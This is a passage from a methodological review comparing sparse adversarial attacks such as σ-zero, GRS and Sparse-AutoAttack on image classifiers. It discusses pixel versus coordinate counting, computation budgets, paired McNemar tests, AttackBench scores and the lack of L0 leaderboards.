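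The results also complicate the explanation that these models' gradients are misleading, because FMN and σ-zero rely on gradients and can both beat Sparse-RS here. Sparse-PGD and GRS always stay within the pixel limit and change pixels drastically, whereas σ-zero can pass through images with many smaller changes before it removes most of them. Smaller changes keep the gradient more accurate. With σ at 1, the stand-in also penalises small changes much less, which probably makes it easier for σ-zero to pass through such images. Neither paper tests whether this difference between the attacks explains the results.

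### The comparison of November 2026

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero under different conditions.

| | *σ-zero* | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* |
|---|---|---|
| Changes counted | Coordinates | Pixels |
| Main limits on CIFAR-10 | 24, 50 and 100 | 20 |
| Iterations | Mostly 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sparse-RS queries | Twice the number of iterations | Same as the number of iterations |
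| σ-zero's settings | Default, plus an adjusted version for L0-trained models | Default |
| σ-zero's stopping rule in fixed-limit tests | Stops once within the limit | Runs to the end |

At 20 pixels, σ-zero left between 18.8% and 37.1% robust accuracy on the nine models, all trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, while Sparse-AutoAttack left at most 13.7%. Even PGD₀ was stronger than σ-zero on six of the nine. In the earlier paper, PGD₀ had been much weaker than σ-zero. On one L∞-trained model at 24 coordinates, for example, PGD₀ left 61.8% robust accuracy and σ-zero left 22.9%.

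σ-zero did better on ImageNet at 50 pixels. It was statistically level with GRS on two of five models and between 1.5 and 10.8 points weaker on the others. On one L∞-trained ResNet-50, it left 6.9%, slightly less than the 7.6% left by the whole Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble.

### What explains the difference

The unit of counting probably explains most of the gap on the nine CIFAR-10 models. Suppose an attacker can fool a model either by completely repainting 15 pixels, which changes 45 coordinates, or by changing one colour value in each of 25 pixels. σ-zero's objective favours the second option because it changes only 25 coordinates, but only the first option meets a 20-pixel limit. Once a pixel has changed, changing its other two colour values doesn't add to the pixel count, but σ-zero counts each of them as another change.

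The results fit this explanation. Both papers tested σ-zero on the same three L∞-trained ImageNet models, though on different images. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Model | σ-zero, 50 coordinates, 1,000 iterations | σ-zero, 50 pixels, 10,000 iterations | Sparse-AutoAttack, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.2% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.6% | 6.9% | 7.6% |
| XCiT transformer | 34.9% | 37.2% | 28.4% |

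A limit of 50 pixels allows up to 150 coordinate changes, but σ-zero did little better under it than under a limit of 50 coordinates, even with ten times as many iterations. On CIFAR-10, the results at 20 pixels also resemble the earlier ones at 24 coordinates, where σ-zero reduced the accuracy of seven L∞- and L2-trained models to between 18.6% and 26.0%. At 50 coordinates, it reduced the accuracy of all seven to less than 6%.

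Adapting σ-zero to pixels looks simple. Its stand-in for the L0 norm could use the combined size of the changes to a pixel's three color channels, and its threshold could restore whole pixels. Neither paper reports trying this.

The search for the smallest change matters less, at least when both the attack and the evaluator count coordinates. On four CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 24 changed coordinates, stopping σ-zero once it was within the limit raised its success rate by at most 0.6 points. The search could matter more when the evaluator counts pixels, because σ-zero may find an image with 15 changed pixels and then discard it for one with fewer changed coordinates but more changed pixels. Saving every image that satisfies the pixel limit would prevent this with almost no extra computation.

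Minimum-norm attacks also have the advantage that an evaluator can calculate robust accuracy at every limit from one run, because the run gives the smallest change found for each image. Fixed-limit attacks need a separate run for each limit, so a comparison at a single limit doesn't show this advantage.

The number of iterations also affects rankings, particularly for Sparse-RS at low limits. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained model, σ-zero's lead over Sparse-RS at 24 coordinates shrank from 7.8 points with 1,000 iterations to 2.6 with 5,000 and 0.6 with 10,000. Sparse-RS had twice as many queries each time. At 50 coordinates, σ-zero still led by 13 points after 10,000 iterations. On an L∞-trained ImageNet ResNet-50, its lead over the next best attack fell only from 9.1 to 7.9 points. With only 100 iterations, B&B beat σ-zero on several CIFAR-10 models. But a shortage of iterations can't explain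 σ-zero's poor results in 2026, because it had 10,000.

Default settings matter most on the L0-trained models. In the 2026 comparison, σ-zero left sAT with 78.4% robust accuracy and sTRADES with 85.8%, but it ran with settings that had already failed on these models in the 2025 paper. On an ordinary L∞-trained model, Cinà and colleagues varied σ between 0.1 and 0.0000001 and the initial threshold between 0 and 0.5, and the success rate at 24 coordinates stayed between 66.2% and 74.8%. They did not test σ = 1 in that experiment.

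### What remains unsettled

Under limits on the number of coordinates changed, the evidence favours σ-zero over each of the three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack run alone, especially on ImageNet. But Cinà and colleagues did not compare σ-zero with the three combined, and GRS has no published results under these limits. Under limits on the number of pixels changed, GRS and Sparse-AutoAttack have outperformed σ-zero, but only a version of it built to minimise something other than the number of pixels changed.

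The most useful missing test is adjusted σ-zero on sTRADES at 20 pixels. When limited to 24 coordinates, and therefore at most 24 pixels, adjusted σ-zero reduced robust accuracy to 55.2% in 1,000 iterations. The full ensemble reduced it to 61.3% at 20 pixels, with 10,000 iterations for each of its three attacks. The limits differ slightly, so this doesn't prove that σ-zero is stronger, but it suggests that the ensemble misses many adversarial examples on this model.

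### How to compare attacks fairly

Attacks should get the same amount of computation. The number of iterations is a poor measure of it, because a gradient attack needs a forward and a backward pass per iteration, while Sparse-RS needs only a forward pass. Cinà and colleagues counted the two kinds of pass equally and gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, and by that measure Sparse-RS should have had 3,000. But the newer paper also gave Sparse-RS too little computation, only a third of what it gave each gradient attack. In its comparison of GRS with the ensemble, the ensemble had an advantage because it could use more than twice as much computation.

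Developers should choose an attack's settings on images that they don't use in the comparison. Otherwise they may pick settings that happen to suit those images, which gives the tuned attack an unfair advantage over the other attacks. Tuning on the test images is fine when testing a robustness claim, because an adversarial example is valid however the attacker found it.

GRS's developers compared nine variants on ImageNet validation images 0 to 499 and ran the final test on images 1,000 to 1,999. On the two models used for tuning, the chosen settings lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 points on the tuning images and by 2.3 and 2.8 points on the test images, so the gain was not specific to the tuning images. σ-zero and the other competing attacks got no comparable tuning, which may still have favoured GRS.

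Attacks that make random choices also need several runs with different seeds (the numbers that determine those choices). Across three seeds on ImageNet, robust accuracy under GRS had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so a half-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one attack is stronger. On an undefended ResNet-50, GRS did not differ significantly from the ensemble in the main run, but it was significantly weaker with one of the three seeds.

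### A paired test on sTRADES

When two attacks run on the same images, an evaluator can compare them image by image. On sTRADES, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested 2,000 images:

- GRS alone broke 100 images.
- Sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 33.
- On the other 1,867, both attacks had the same result or the model was already wrong.

Only the 133 images in the first two groups show which attack is stronger. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these images would be equally likely to fall in either group. The expected number in each group would be 66.5, with a standard deviation of √133 / 2, or about 5.8 images. The actual split is 5.8 standard deviations from even. By the exact McNemar test, the probability that equally strong attacks would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

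The evidence would be much weaker if the two results were treated as coming from separate samples. With two independent samples of 2,000 images, a gap as large as that between 61.3% and 58.0% robust accuracy would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by some images being easier to attack than others.

On sAT, the split was 66 to 58 in GRS's favour. Two equally strong attacks would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time, so the result doesn't show which is stronger.

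The test accounts only for chance in the selection of images. It can't correct for poor settings or an unsuitable unit of counting, and a significant result on one model may not hold for others. Running many tests also produces false positives. Among the 18 main comparisons between GRS and the ensemble, about one would be expected to be significant at the 5% level even if the attacks were equally strong. Nine were significant, eight of them in GRS's favour, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

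### What AttackBench found

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to compare gradient attacks fairly. They tested 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, with a cap of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To compare fixed-limit attacks with minimum-norm ones, they ran each fixed-limit attack at ten different limits and divided the passes among the runs.

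Their score covers all limits at once. For each model, they plot robust accuracy against the limit and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They then compare it with the area for all the attacks pooled:

score = (B − A) / (B − A_best)

A is the attack's area, A_best is the pooled area, and B is the area if no attack ever succeeded. All three areas are measured up to the limit at which the pooled attacks break every image. If B is 9, A_best is 2 and A is 3.4, the score is (9 − 3.4)/(9 − 2), or 80%. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 100%.

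σ-zero ranked first among the L0 attacks, with average scores of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN came second on both, with 85.3% on CIFAR-10. PGD₀ scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet. These results support σ-zero's lead over other minimum-norm attacks, but they don't settle whether it is stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack, because the benchmark included neither Sparse-PGD nor Sparse-RS. It had only six L0 implementations, two of them versions of FMN. Cinà is the lead author of both the benchmark paper and the σ-zero paper.

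Under L1, the top two attacks were close. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that is not part of L1-AutoAttack, scored 93.2% and L1-APGD scored 90.9%. On ImageNet, L1-APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD scored 97.3%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports using ensembles.

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. L1-APGD's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller limits. The extra starts might have helped if the cap on passes had been larger.

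B&B's ranking varies widely between studies. In Croce and Hein's L1 tests, it was the strongest older attack on most models. In AttackBench, the Foolbox library's version succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L1, even with no limit on the size of the change. In the σ-zero experiments, B&B often stopped early when it failed to find a misclassified starting image, and supplying one fixed the problem. The same failure probably explains the AttackBench result. Cinà, Rony and colleagues also found that B&B's original code crashes if any image in a batch lacks such a starting image, and that Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during projection. An evaluator who counts a crash as a failed attack would overstate the model's robustness.

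### Public leaderboards

The conference version, *AttackBench* (2025), promises a continuously updated leaderboard of attacks that covers L0 and L1. RobustBench ranks defended models under L∞ and L2 limits. No public leaderboard appears to rank defended models under L0 or L1 limits, so developers still choose their own attacks, limits and units.

Anyone building an L0 leaderboard would first have to decide whether to count changed pixels or changed coordinates. Storing the altered images as well as the scores could avoid some of the problems above. Other researchers could then recount the changes in either unit, add new attacks to the pool and run paired tests without repeating the old attacks.
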